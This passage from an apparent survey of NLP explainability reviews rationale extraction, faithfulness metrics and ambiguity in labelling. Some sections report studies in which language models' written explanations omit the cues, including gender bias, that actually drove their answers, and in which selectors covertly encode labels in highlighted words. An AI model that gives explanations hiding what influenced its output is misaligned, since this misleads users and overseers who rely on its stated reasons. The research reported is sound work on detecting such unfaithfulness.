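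Jain and colleagues also asked people to label texts from the rationales alone. For film reviews, people were right 92% of the time with continuous FRESH rationales and 99% with human rationales. However, they were right 84% of the time with random passages of the same length, so most of that success came from how easy film reviews are to classify. For the questions about a passage, they were right 69% of the time with FRESH rationales and 65% with random ones.

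Jain and colleagues describe FRESH as faithful by construction because the final classifier receives only the rationale. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't explain why those words were selected or how the classifier used them. The first limitation matters because the scores used to select the rationale come from a model that read the full text. Words outside the rationale can therefore still influence the label by affecting which words the final classifier receives.

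### How a highlight can mislead

Suppose that a jointly trained selector learns to keep "a" when the full review looks favourable and "that" when it looks unfavourable.

| Review | Kept word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Superb acting in a film that drags | a | positive |
| A dull plot that wastes a fine cast | that | negative |

The predictor learns that "a" goes with positive ratings and "that" with negative ones. Its labels are as accurate as the selector's own classification of the reviews, and the penalties are small because the rationale is a single word. The predictor received only "a", so this rationale satisfies the usual definition of faithfulness for select-then-predict models. Yet the user learns nothing about why the first review counts as positive, because the selector has classified the review itself and encoded the result in the word it kept. The position or number of the kept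 words would work equally well as a code.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call these "Trojan explanations". To test whether trained models could produce them, they tried to predict each model's label from only the positions of the words it highlighted. On film reviews, they succeeded 69% of the time for Lei and colleagues' design and 54% for FRESH, compared with 50% for guessing. On news articles with four possible topics, they succeeded 41% and 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

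These results don't prove that the predictors relied on position, because a selector that chose text for its meaning would also produce a pattern if, say, disappointed reviewers tended to save their verdict for the last paragraph. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude only that nothing in the training rules out such codes. *Distribution Matching for Rationalization* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) also requires the rationale to produce internal features and outputs similar to those of the full text. This should make an arbitrary code harder to learn, although it doesn't exclude one.

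A highlight that looks sensible can be more troubling. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and was "only disappointed that it's so short". The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but it has also learned from human rationales, in which people avoid citing a country as a reason. It therefore passes on "disappointed". In ordinary text this word is an unreliable sign, since people also write "not disappointed". But if the selector passes it on only when "Iran" has already led it to expect a negative label, the predictor will learn that the word nearly always goes with a negative label. The user sees an innocent mistake about one word and cannot discover the prejudice behind it.

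Jacovi and Goldberg trace the problem to what readers assume a highlight means. A reader may take it as a summary, selected before the label was decided and containing everything that informed the decision, or as evidence, selected afterward to support the decision. They present these as likely assumptions, not survey findings. Select-then-predict models suggest the summary reading, but it may be wrong when the selector has learned from the labels, because the selector may in effect classify the text before selecting any words. The evidence reading fails too, because the model is supposed to decide only after the words are selected.

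One proposal reverses the usual order of selecting words and then classifying them. The classifier first labels the full text, the selector then picks some words, and the program checks that the same classifier gives those words alone the same label. The highlight can't cause the label, because the classifier has already produced it, and accuracy doesn't suffer. The classifier must also handle fragments, so its training includes randomly highlighted texts.

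A highlight can pass this check without revealing what the classifier relied on. If a classifier labels our film review positive because of "film", it may also label "Superb acting" positive when it receives only those two words. The highlight "Superb acting" would then pass, even though the review's label depended on "film". Jacovi and Goldberg recognise that many selections can pass, and prefer those that explain why the classifier chose one label over another.

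### Extracting a rationale from a finished classifier

Post-hoc extractors also start from a label that the classifier has already given, but they look for words with a measurable effect on it. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, present a method called MaRC, which treats this as an optimisation problem. Each word receives a mask value between 0 and 1, and the program blends the word with an uninformative substitute:

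x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)b

Here x is the word's embedding, λ is its mask value, and b is the embedding of a padding token, the filler that developers add to make short texts the same length as long ones. A mask value near 1 keeps the word, and a value near 0 replaces it with filler. The program also swaps λ and 1 − λ to build the complement, x̃ᶜ, which contains whatever the mask removed.

Starting from some initial mask, the program repeatedly adjusts the values to minimise

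−log p(c | x̃) + log p(c | x̃ᶜ) + α₁(average λ)² − α₂(average log σ)

where p(c | x̃) is the classifier's probability for label c when it receives the masked text, and α₁ and α₂ set the strength of the last two terms. The first term makes the kept words sufficient for the label. The second makes the rationale comprehensive by lowering the probability of the label for the words left over. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", the first term may be satisfied with one of them, but the second pushes the program to keep both. The third term penalises keeping a lot of text.

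The σ in the last term makes the rationale compact. MaRC doesn't set each λ directly. Every word i has a weight wᵢ and a spread σᵢ, and the mask value of word j is

λⱼ = sigmoid( Σᵢ wᵢ × exp(−(i − j)² / σᵢ) )

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A word with a weight of 4 and a spread of 2 adds 4 to its own total, about 2.4 to each neighbour's and 0.5 to the words two places away. With a spread of 0.5, it adds only 0.5 to each neighbour and almost nothing beyond. Since the last term rewards large spreads, neighbouring words tend to enter or leave the rationale together. "Not" is therefore likely to stay with "good". The program can still choose a small spread where a sharp boundary lowers the total.

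Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on film reviews with a BERT classifier. MaRC agreed with human rationales better than the other methods tested, with a token-level F1 of 0.473 against 0.436 for the next best. Its advantage was larger when they counted a human-marked passage as found only if a highlighted passage overlapped it by more than half (0.163 against 0.125 for occlusion). However, sampled Shapley values did better on both measures of faithfulness, scoring 0.728 for comprehensiveness against MaRC's 0.518.

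A further experiment helps explain this pattern. Without the term that rewards large spreads, MaRC's score for finding passages fell from 0.163 to 0.091, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness hardly changed. People usually mark whole phrases, so a method that favours whole phrases will match their markings more closely, even if it describes the classifier no better. MaRC is also slow because it usually needs hundreds of runs of the classifier, and one text can take two to three minutes.

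Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, start from the attribution methods themselves. Researchers usually pick one method, one rationale length and one format for a whole dataset, although the best choice may vary from text to text. Their extractor makes these choices separately for each text:

1. Score the words with six methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and attention.
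2. Build candidate rationales from each set of scores, both as the top-scoring words and as the top-scoring continuous passage, at every length up to a limit.
3. Mask each candidate in the full text and run the classifier again.
4. Keep the candidate whose removal changes the classifier's probabilities the most.

For a text of 300 words and a limit of 20%, there are 60 possible lengths, so the extractor would have to compare 720 candidates. Chrysostomou and Aletras save time by increasing the length in steps of 2% of the text, which leaves 120 candidates.

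A flexible limit on rationale length can help with very short texts. For "It's just incredibly dull", an extractor with a fixed limit of 20% of the text selects only "incredibly". With a limit of 40%, it selects "incredibly dull".

The table compares the full method with the best fixed choice for each dataset and measure. Chrysostomou and Aletras normalise both measures so that higher is better.

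| Task | Comprehensiveness: fixed | Comprehensiveness: per text | Sufficiency: fixed | Sufficiency: per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Questions about a passage | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| News topics | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Abstracts of clinical trials | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

Comprehensiveness rose on every task, but this was nearly guaranteed by design, because it measures the same effect of removal that the extractor uses to choose a rationale. The full method did worse on every task on sufficiency, which is the more independent test. Chrysostomou and Aletras attribute this to its shorter rationales. When they kept the length fixed and let only the scoring method vary, the rationales were significantly more sufficient than those of single methods in 18 of 24 comparisons.

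Choosing a method separately for each text also means that a user can't safely compare the highlights of two reviews. One highlight may come from LIME and the other from attention, and these methods calculate different things.

### Reasons in sentences

When a large language model generates a label before its written explanation, the explanation can't have influenced the label. When the reasoning comes first, the label can still depend on a word in the document that the reasoning never mentions, and reading the explanation won't reveal whether it does.

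Researchers therefore change the input and observe whether the label and the stated reason change with it. Suppose a model labels a post as hate speech, and a researcher replaces the name of one religious group with another. If the label changes but the explanations never mention the group, they have left out something that affected the label. If an explanation cites the group but the label stays the same, the result is harder to interpret. The post may also contain an insult that is enough to produce the label by itself, just as a review may still be labeled positive after "superb" is deleted because it also contains "excellent".

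Another test adds a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that suggests an answer. If the model follows the suggestion, a faithful explanation would have to mention it. Turpin and colleagues ran early tests of this kind in 2023. According to *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, they found that written reasoning could leave out the cues that had influenced an answer and argue for the wrong answer on other grounds.

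*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on that work. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. One was an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man, and the other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. They repeated the question 100 times, then swapped only the candidates' genders.

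| | Original | Genders swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the 54-year-old | 26% (a man) | 70% (a woman) |
| Chose the 26-year-old | 74% (a woman) | 30% (a man) |
| Explanations that cite traits or skills | 85% | 83% |
| Explanations that cite age | 62% | 72% |
| Explanations that cite gender | 0% | 0% |

The model favored the woman both times, and its explanations never mentioned gender. One explanation cited the younger woman's problem-solving, and another, after the swap, cited the older woman's life experience. Each explanation would seem reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

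Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a measure. They divide a question into concepts, such as the candidates' ages, and calculate two numbers for each. The causal effect is how far the distribution of answers shifts when the concept changes and everything else stays the same:

effect of concept = average over alternative values of Σ p′(y) × ln[p′(y) / p(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, p′(y) is its probability after the change, and the sum covers all possible answers. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the probabilities don't change. For the gender swap it is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. The second number is how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered, which for gender is 0.

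The faithfulness score is the correlation, across all the concepts in the question, between the effect of changing a concept and how often the explanations cite it. Suppose that changing the skills had an effect of 0.05 and changing the ages an effect of 0.10 (both invented for illustration), and that the explanations cited them 84% and 67% of the time. With gender at 0.42 and 0%, the correlation would be close to −1, because the explanations cite concepts with larger effects less often.

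To apply this to whole datasets, Matton and colleagues use a second language model to list the concepts, write the altered questions and judge which concepts each explanation treats as influential. Because every answer costs money, they collect only a limited number per question. They then pool the results in a statistical model that assumes similar concepts have effects of similar size within one dataset.

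In tests of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions designed to reveal social bias, the explanations sometimes hid the influence of bias, and for all three models they also hid the influence of safety measures. On medical questions, the explanations made misleading claims about which evidence had affected the answer. Knowing what an explanation hides is more useful than a low score alone. An employer who knew about the nurse example could stop using the model to compare men with women, and a developer would know which bias to correct.

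The method relies on changing one concept without changing another, which is difficult in ordinary language. Changing an age from 26 to 54 also suggests decades of experience, so the measured effect of age includes the effect of whatever the model infers from it. The correlation ignores the overall rate at which explanations cite concepts, so a model that cited every concept half as often as another would receive the same score. Companies have replaced all three models with newer ones, so the results don't show how often today's models conceal an influence.

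### Explanations of right and wrong predictions

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* uses a simpler method that doesn't require altered questions. Its author, Avinash Patil, had the language model DeepSeek-R1 label more than 100,000 texts and explain each label. He then trained simple linear classifiers on the same tasks. In a linear classifier, each word's contribution to the score is its weight multiplied by a measure of its prominence in the text, so there is no dispute about how much each word contributed. For each text, Patil took the five strongest words for a label and the five strongest against it, and counted how many appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. The table gives the average share for one type of linear classifier.

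| Task | Supporting words cited: correct label | Supporting words cited: wrong label | Opposing words cited: correct label | Opposing words cited: wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of entity | 52% | 30% | 12% | 21% |
| News topics | 53% | 47% | 15% | 25% |
| Film reviews | 28% | 21% | 13% | 20% |

Explanations of correct labels cited more supporting words and fewer opposing ones. The pattern held on all three tasks and with a second type of linear classifier. It was weakest for film reviews, perhaps because the language that expresses a reviewer's opinion varies more than the language that indicates a news article's topic.

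Patil takes this as evidence that the explanations track predictive words in the text and aren't purely made up afterwards, but the pattern may simply result from how he defines supporting and opposing words. In one place he defines them relative to the label that the language model predicted, but when describing his procedure he defines them relative to the label that the linear classifier predicted. Under the second definition, if DeepSeek-R1 wrongly calls a favourable review negative and the linear classifier gets it right, the "opposing" words are the negative ones, and any explanation that argues for "negative" will cite them. A model that invented a justification for whatever label it had produced would therefore show the same pattern.

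Patil says that the comparison measures agreement with outside evidence, not faithfulness to DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning. He did check whether the words mattered to the model by deleting them from news articles. Its accuracy was 84.8% without the supporting words, 85.4% without a random set of words and 87.7% without the opposing words. Deleting supporting words rather than random ones changed about 7% of the labels. The words therefore had some influence on the labels, but this experiment didn't involve the explanations. To test whether an explanation cites the words that influenced the label, one would have to delete the words it cites, delete equally prominent words it leaves out, and compare how often the label changes.

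## How is faithfulness tested, and why do the tests disagree?

Most tests of faithfulness remove or replace words and record how the classifier's score changes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three of them. In simplified form, for tests that remove words, the formulas are:

sufficiency of R = f(x) − f(R alone)

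comprehensiveness of R = f(x) − f(x without R)

infidelity of φ = average over S of [ Σ φᵢ − (f(x) − f(x without S)) ]²

Here f is the probability of the label that the classifier chose for the full text x, and R is a rationale. In the formula for infidelity, S is a set of words that the tester removes, and Σ φᵢ is the sum of their attributions. A faithful rationale should have low sufficiency, because the probability should fall little when the classifier sees only the rationale, and high comprehensiveness, because the probability should fall a lot when the rationale is removed. A faithful attribution should have low infidelity, because the sum of the attributions should be close to the fall in probability when the words in S are removed.

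Sufficiency and comprehensiveness became standard through ERASER, a collection of datasets with human rationales that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) still uses both to test explanations of large language models.

### A three-token example

Suppose a text consists of the tokens a, b and c, and the classifier gives these probabilities (invented for illustration) for its chosen label:

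| Tokens present | Probability |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.95 |
| a, b | 0.70 |
| a, c | 0.95 |
| b, c | 0.94 |
| a | 0.93 |
| b | 0.62 |
| c | 0.60 |

The two obvious candidates for a one-token rationale score as follows:

| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02 | 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01 |
| {c} | 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 | 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 |

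{a} is the better rationale by sufficiency, but {c} is better by comprehensiveness. Both results are correct. Token a is enough for the label, but the classifier doesn't need it, because b and c together do almost as well. Token c is not enough alone, but removing it lowers the score, because b counts against the label when c doesn't follow it, as the word "not" might.

A longer rationale can score well on both tests. For example, {a, c} has a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.33. But the whole text also has a sufficiency of 0, so researchers usually compare rationales of equal length.

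Infidelity doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on which sets of tokens the tester removes. Consider two attributions for the same text:

| Attribution | Infidelity, removing one token at a time | Infidelity, removing two at a time |
|---|---|---|
| a 0.01, b 0, c 0.25 | 0 | 0.058 |
| a 0.33, b 0.02, c 0 | 0.055 | 0 |

One attribution ranks a as most important and the other ranks c, and each scores perfectly under one version of the test but poorly under the other.

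The tests also differ in other details. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* counts how often the label changes, not how far the confidence falls. If the classifier has only two labels, no removal in the three-token example changes the label, so {a} and {c} would tie. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* averages the results for the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens. Sarpong and Commey describe another test, which measures how close the attributions come to completeness, but Shapley values and integrated gradients pass it by construction.

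### Texts unlike anything in training

These tests, like the attribution methods that remove words, give the classifier texts that differ from its training data. If its confidence falls, the cause may be the loss of evidence or the strangeness of the new text. The 0.60 for c in the example might reflect how unusual a one-token text is for the classifier.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much accuracy can fall simply because altered inputs are unfamiliar to a model. They trained a network that classified 76.68% of photographs correctly, then replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information, and most of the original fall came from the unfamiliar images.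 The effect may be smaller for text, but in every test that deletes words, a fall in accuracy could likewise come from unfamiliar input rather than lost information.

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is to remove and retrain:

1. Calculate attributions for every example in the training and test data.
2. Replace the highest-ranked features, say the top 10%, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model on the altered training data and measure its accuracy on the altered test data.
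4. Repeat the procedure with randomly chosen features, and with larger shares.

If accuracy falls further than it does when random features are removed, the attributions probably identified useful information. The new model is trained on altered examples, so they are no longer unlike its training data. However, the attributions explain the original model's decisions. The procedure also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues had to generate 540 altered datasets and train five networks for each setting.

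If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is ambiguous. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." An attribution may correctly identify "great" as the word the classifier used, but a new classifier retrained without "great" can learn to use "liked" instead. They therefore recalculate the attributions after each round of retraining, so that "liked" rises to the top of the ranking and is removed in the next round.

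Madsen and colleagues tried this recalculation with four attribution methods on eight datasets and two kinds of network. No method was consistently best. Integrated gradients needed about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient and was rarely worth the extra computation. Recalculating the ranking solves the problem of redundant words, but every ranking after the first explains a newly trained classifier, which moves the test further from the original one. Madsen and colleagues also consider the procedure infeasible for SHAP and difficult for large language models.

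An option that needs less computation, used in *F-Fidelity* (Zheng et al., 2025), is to fine-tune the classifier once on texts with missing words and then test it. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) says that the fine-tuning still takes hours for each dataset, and that the result describes how the classifier would behave if it could handle such texts, not how the classifier in use behaves. A developer could avoid the second problem by deploying the fine-tuned classifier, provided it still classifies ordinary texts as well as the original.

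Researchers can also test an attribution method on a shortcut they planted themselves. For example, they might add a meaningless token to the positive reviews in the training data, confirm that the classifier relies on it, and check whether the method ranks it first. Madsen and colleagues regard this as the most valid of the alternatives they reviewed, but its scope is narrow. A classifier may behave very differently on texts with the shortcut than on texts without it, so a method that finds a planted token may still misdescribe how the classifier handles irony or negation.

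*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) takes the opposite approach, using training data in which no word or position indicates a label. If an explanation method still favours certain words or positions, the preference should come from the method. Such a method should also do badly on faithfulness tests, although the paper expects unfaithfulness to be hard to detect when the classifier relies on nothing in particular.

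### Random words as a yardstick

Basu and Chakraborty leave the classifier unchanged and remove words in two ways. They either delete every word outside the rationale or replace those words with words from other texts in the dataset, after excluding words that indicate a label. Replacement keeps the text at its normal length, but the new words may still hint at a label.

In both versions, Basu and Chakraborty compare the rationale with 50 random word sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserve less of the original score than the rationale does, so an explanation no better than chance has a win rate of about 50%. They tested seven open language models on four English tasks, using the top 20% of tokens. The table gives three of the results for attention weights.

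| Model and task | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, pairs of sentences | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, pairs of sentences | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention looks either faithful or worse than random, depending on what replaces the removed text. The choice of replacement moved the win rate across 55%, the level Basu and Chakraborty require as positive evidence, in 5 of 28 comparisons. In the other 23, the verdict stayed the same. They recommend reporting both versions of the test and treating the difference between the results as a measure of uncertainty.

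With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had win rates below 50%. Most of these used gradient-based attribution, which often gave the highest values to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. Several of the 18 had win rates above 47%, so close to chance that "worse than random" may be too strong. Even so, ordinary comprehensiveness or sufficiency scores wouldn't have revealed the problem, because removing almost any words lowers a classifier's confidence.

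The comparison with random words is especially important when a classifier receives a new kind of text. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, fine-tuned BERT on six collections of reviews and tested each classifier on its own collection and two others. They expected explanations to become less faithful on unfamiliar reviews. To compare results, they used normalised scores:

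normalised sufficiency = (S(R) − S(0)) / (1 − S(0))

normalised comprehensiveness = max(0, f(x) − f(x without R)) / (1 − S(0))

where S(R) = 1 − max(0, f(x) − f(R alone)) and S(0) is the same quantity for an input of zeros. Higher is better for both. The table gives normalised comprehensiveness for a classifier trained on Yelp reviews of businesses. "Scaled attention" is the attention weight multiplied by its gradient.

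| Test texts | Classifier's F1 | Random words | DeepLIFT | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 96.9 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Film-review sentences | 86.8 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Long film reviews | 88.6 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

The classifier became less accurate on film reviews, but DeepLIFT's score rose from 0.16 to 0.21 and 0.23. The score for random words rose by the same amount, so DeepLIFT's lead over them stayed at 0.04. Perhaps the classifier's predictions were easier to disturb on unfamiliar texts. Scaled attention's lead did grow on long film reviews, from 0.08 to 0.15. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that users should trust a method on new kinds of text only if it beats random words, and should judge it by the margin.

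Comparing scores with a random baseline makes them easier to interpret, but sufficiency and comprehensiveness can still rank tokens differently. In the three-token example, {a} has by far the best sufficiency of any single token, while {c} has by far the best comprehensiveness.

### What sufficiency measures

Sufficiency compares a classifier's output on the rationale alone with its output on the full text, so it measures the effect of adding the remaining words. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) therefore proposes the name "contextual impact", although researchers often read low sufficiency as a sign that a rationale is informative. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier is more confident that a review is positive when it receives only the human rationale, "the greatest family-oriented", than when it receives the whole sentence. Sufficiency is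 negative in this case because the other words lower the classifier's confidence in that label.

A sufficiency near zero also doesn't show that the other words have no effect. In the three-token example, {a} has a sufficiency of 0.02. Adding b to a lowers the score by 0.23, and adding c then raises it by 0.25. The two effects almost cancel, so someone who looked only at the sufficiency would miss both.

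Kamp and colleagues tested whether low sufficiency goes with useful rationales. They fine-tuned four small language models on six datasets with human rationales, three times for each task, and calculated sufficiency for every test text. At the extremes, texts with low sufficiency were harder to classify, although they should be easier if low sufficiency meant an informative rationale. The table compares the 10% of texts with the highest sufficiency and the 10% with the lowest, for classifiers also trained on the rationales.

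| Classifier | Difference in accuracy, task where rationales helped most | Difference in accuracy, task where they helped least |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | +62 points | +15 points |
| GPT-Neo | +75 points | +38 points |
| Pythia | +9 points | +4 points |
| ModernBERT | +1 point | −7 points |

A positive number means the classifier was right more often on texts with high sufficiency. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency reflects how the rationale interacts with its context, not how strong the rationale is.

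Their conclusion follows from the formula, but the table supports it less than it appears to. Kamp and colleagues calculated sufficiency from the probability of the correct label, not of the label the classifier chose. When a classifier gets a full text wrong, it gives the correct label a low probability, and subtracting another probability from that can't produce a high sufficiency score. Texts with very high sufficiency are therefore almost certain to be ones the classifier gets right. This problem illustrates Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that a test of faithfulness should not depend on correct labels.

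Across whole datasets, Kamp and colleagues found no significant correlation between sufficiency and the benefit of training on rationales. For BERT the correlation was −0.49, in the direction they had originally expected, but with only six data points this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33).

They also combined several people's rationales for hate speech in two ways, keeping either every word that anyone had marked or only the words that everyone had marked. Sufficiency was lower for all four models with the first method. They take this as a sign that the words only some people marked are informative, but the difference might be due to length alone, since a longer rationale leaves out less of the text.

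### Is there one true measure of faithfulness?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree because they differ in which comparisons they make, which model responses they count as favourable, and how they combine the responses into one number. They rewrite eight existing tests in terms of these three choices without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The table describes five of the eight.

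| Test | Comparison with the original text | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Text without the rationale | The score falls | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | Rationale alone | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Infidelity | Texts altered in various ways | The score changes by the amount the attributions predict | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Texts with random sets of features replaced | The score falls more when the replaced features have larger attributions | Correlation |
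| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Texts with low-ranked features altered | The score moves little in either direction | Average |

They also prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can each rank explanations in the opposite order from the others. Their proof uses a model with four features and three attributions, each of which scores best on a different test. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the tests can disagree even without a token like b, which lowers the score unless another token accompanies it.

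In their view, faithfulness always means that an explanation is accurate about the model, but a highlight or a list of numbers can be read in more than one way. A reader may take a highlighted phrase to mean that the label depended on it, or that the phrase alone would have been enough to produce the label. The tester has to choose one of these readings before measuring anything, and the choice should depend on how people will use the explanation. Someone who wants to edit a removed post so that the platform will accept it needs to know which words the label depends on, so comprehensiveness is the better test. A moderator who has time to read only the highlighted passage needs to know whether the classifier would have given the same label from that passage alone, which sufficiency measures.

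The tests can disagree even when there is no noise. In the three-token example, every score is exact, yet {a} and {c} still change places. The same computation makes it true both that a was enough and that c was harder to do without, and no one-token rationale can convey both facts. The disagreement therefore can't be explained by saying that the computation has one correct account and that the tests are imperfect measures of how close an explanation comes to it.

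Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, offer a more mathematical case for a single standard. They prove that one attribution would be optimal under ten different tests if, for any collection of sets of words, its totals matched the falls in the score as closely as possible. The proof assumes that such an attribution exists, and the three-token example shows that it may not:

- Removing a lowers the score by 0.01, and removing c lowers it by 0.25. The attribution of c must therefore be larger than that of a.
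- Removing b and c lowers the score by 0.02, and removing a and b lowers it by 0.35. The total for a and b must therefore be larger than the total for b and c, which means that the attribution of a must be larger than that of c.

No pair of numbers can satisfy both conditions. Guo and colleagues also replace the squared error in infidelity with a correlation. Multiplying every attribution by ten would leave the correlation unchanged but make the predicted drops in the model's output badly wrong, so their version no longer tests whether the attributions are the right size. They trained a network to produce attributions that do well on all ten tests, and it had the best overall results across 12 tasks with images, text and tables. A good compromise is therefore often possible, but a user who needs to know what the label depended on is still better served by a test that measures this directly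 than by an average of all ten tests.

Shanklin and colleagues are right about the choice between sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but they admit only tests that compare a fixed model's scores for different inputs. This excludes remove-and-retrain tests and the view that a faithful explanation must match the steps inside the network. They find a shared idea of accuracy in all eight tests partly because of how they selected them, and they restrict their conclusion to tests of this kind.

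Differences in the purpose of the explanation don't account for every disagreement between tests. If c scores 0.60 only because the classifier behaves unreliably when given a single token, that score is not good evidence of how the classifier used c in the full text, whatever the explanation is for. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, such as what to replace removed words with, may be matters of measurement in one setting and of purpose in another. In their case study of notices that tell applicants why a lender refused them credit, the purpose supported some choices and left others open.

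This freedom also lets companies run several tests and report the most flattering one. Shanklin and colleagues want testers to publish their choices and the reasons for them. This safeguard would be stronger if testers had to do so before seeing any results.

### Stability under paraphrase

Stability tests ask whether an explanation stays the same when a small change to the text should not matter. Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, tested SHAP explanations of sentiment classifiers in this way. They replaced words with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, with a probability of 20% for each replacement. They then calculated a stability score, which is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP values of two texts with the same label:

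cosine similarity = (v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the lists of SHAP values for the two texts. The result is 1 if the lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The table gives results for test texts.

| Classifier and texts | Original | Paraphrased | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film-review sentences | 0.110 | 0.095 | −14% |
| BERT, long film reviews | 0.149 | 0.134 | −10% |
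| RoBERTa, film-review sentences | 0.200 | 0.179 | −10% |
| RoBERTa, long film reviews | 0.189 | 0.170 | −10% |
| DistilBERT, long film reviews | 0.012 | 0.010 | −15% |

For BERT on film-review sentences, the fall was statistically significant in a sample of 200 (p = 0.021). Sakib and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing makes explanations less stable.

However, their score compares different texts that share a label, first in their original wording and then after paraphrasing, rather than comparing each text with its own paraphrase. Two positive reviews may praise different things in different words, so a classifier can reasonably treat them differently. The original scores were already close to zero. The fall shows that explanations of different reviews were slightly less similar to each other after paraphrasing, but not how much the explanation of any one review changed. SHAP's sampling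 error also affects the score, as Sakib and colleagues acknowledge.

*Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes a more direct test by Ding and Koehn, which replaces tokens without changing the decision and compares the attributions for the original and altered texts. A related measure checks whether the most important tokens keep their ranking. Running the explanation method twice on the original text would show how much of any difference is sampling error.

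Even a direct test of stability can't establish faithfulness by itself. A method that always highlights the first word is perfectly stable, but its explanations don't depend on the classifier. A faithful explanation may also have to change when a synonym replaces a word. If a classifier recognises "superb" but not the synonym, it may reach the same label from another word, and the attributions should then move to that word. The consistency measures in Atanasova and colleagues' comparison handle this better because they require similar explanations only where the classifier processes two texts in similar ways.

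## What happens when the text can be read in more than one way?

Measures of plausibility compare an explanation with the ones people would give, but people may read the same text differently. Much of the research on this problem uses natural language inference (NLI). An NLI item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if the premise makes it false, and "neutral" if the premise does neither. The task needs no specialist knowledge, yet people often disagree about the label.

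### One premise, two labels

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, pair the premise "John and Anna are married" with the hypothesis "John and Anna are not a couple". The right label depends on how one reads the premise.

| Reading of the premise | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| They are married to each other | Contradiction | People who are married to each other are a couple |
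| Each of them is married | Neutral | Their spouses may be other people |

Of nine crowdworkers who labelled the pair, five chose neutral and four chose contradiction. When the premise was that John and Anna were married to each other, all nine chose contradiction. When it was that they were both married, seven chose neutral and two chose entailment, perhaps because they took "both" to suggest that the two had different spouses.

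For the ambiguous examples in the experiment, rewriting the unclear sentence raised agreement from a kappa of 0.12 to 0.67. Liu and colleagues also showed workers the possible readings of each sentence, and on average 93.7% of workers accepted all of them. Most people who had chosen one label could therefore see the reading behind the other. However, linguists had already identified these examples as ambiguous, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the disagreement in an ordinary dataset comes from ambiguity.

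Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, describe two other causes. Instructions may be vague, for example about how to label a hypothesis that is a question. Annotators may also have different habits, such as choosing entailment whenever the two sentences share many words. Jayaweera and Dorr say that no established method separates these causes from ambiguity, but they consider ambiguity the most reliable sign of a real difference in interpretation because it comes from the text itself.

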